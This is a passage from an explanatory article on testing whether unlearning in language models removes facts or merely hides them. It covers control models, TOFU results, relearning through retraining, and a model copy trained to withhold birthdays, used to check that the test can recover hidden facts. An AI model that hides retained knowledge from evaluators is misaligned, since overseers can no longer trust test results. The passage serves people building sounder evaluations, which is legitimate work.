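The substitute fails when a model can infer a fact from what it is allowed to keep. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the control's loss on the forgotten answers was about 0.5 to 2 nats because the invented authors resemble one another in style, compared with about 8 on newly invented questions. The ranking test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, and Yang and Yeung conclude that no achievable amount of forgetting would have been enough to pass.

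They prove a general version of this problem. Suppose two situations look identical to a tester without a control, but in one the remaining data imply the forgotten fact. The two situations then need different thresholds, but any rule the tester follows gives the same verdict in both, so it must be wrong in one. In such cases the tester should report "uncertified".

A second difficulty is that a model can use related knowledge to rebuild what it has lost. A control with the same related knowledge solves this in principle, because it can rebuild the skill too. But the tester then has to decide how much related knowledge the control should have, and a skill such as programming has no independent facts to hold out. The tester is left comparing recovery curves, which is informative only while the control is far behind the original.

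Yang and Yeung offer a way to detect facts that a model can infer. They take a model that never learned a fact, give it the question along with supporting evidence, and compare its loss with that of the model that learned the fact. If the losses are close, the fact is easy to infer and the test should not include it. In 25 controlled settings, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true value, which they could calculate because they had trained controls.

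A finite budget also gives only a bound. This is normal in security, and a claim should state its budget and its uncertainty. For example, one of Yang and Yeung's selection rules never chose a suppression method in 45 combinations. If those were independent trials, the true rate of choosing one could still be as high as 6.4%. Because the combinations come from only nine models, that limit could be as high as 28.3%.

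The bound also applies in only one direction. If held-out facts come back in the treated model but not in an equally trained control, the test shows that the method hid them, and a larger budget can't reverse that finding.

The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that different threats need different tests. According to Deeb and Roger, retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others addresses attackers who don't know the hidden information. The time a model takes to relearn is more relevant to attackers who have the material but little computing power, and ordinary prompting tests for accidental leaks. Membership inference, a privacy test, fits none of these threats.

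Privacy needs a stricter version of the common test. To prevent misuse, the treated model must do no better than the control, but to hide whose data a company deleted, it must not do noticeably worse either. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed Yang and Yeung's ranking test, which checks only for leftover knowledge, just 28% were within retraining noise of the never-learned level. The common test does not apply to an attribute such as gender, which has no obvious control.

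One test can show whether a method hid particular facts or skills that a developer could have left out of the training data, but it can't settle every question about a treated network.

### What a smaller test could still establish

A developer without a control can still run much of the test on factual knowledge. Before unlearning, they set aside several hundred of the facts to be unlearned, choosing ones that nobody could infer from the others, and write invented facts of the same kind. After unlearning, they retrain the model on the rest of the forgotten facts at several learning rates and record its accuracy on both the set-aside and the invented facts. Accuracy on the invented facts shows how well a model can score through guessing and practice with the question format.

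If accuracy on the set-aside facts rises well above that level, the method hid them. If it doesn't, the developer can claim that the test recovered nothing within this budget, and can say how much knowledge the sample of questions might have missed. That claim would be much narrower than "the model no longer knows this", but an outsider with the weights and the questions could check it.

The developer can also test whether the procedure recovers hidden facts by running it on a copy of the model trained to withhold them, as Deeb and Roger did with birthdays. If it recovers nothing from that copy either, the negative result on the original model is little evidence that the facts were removed.
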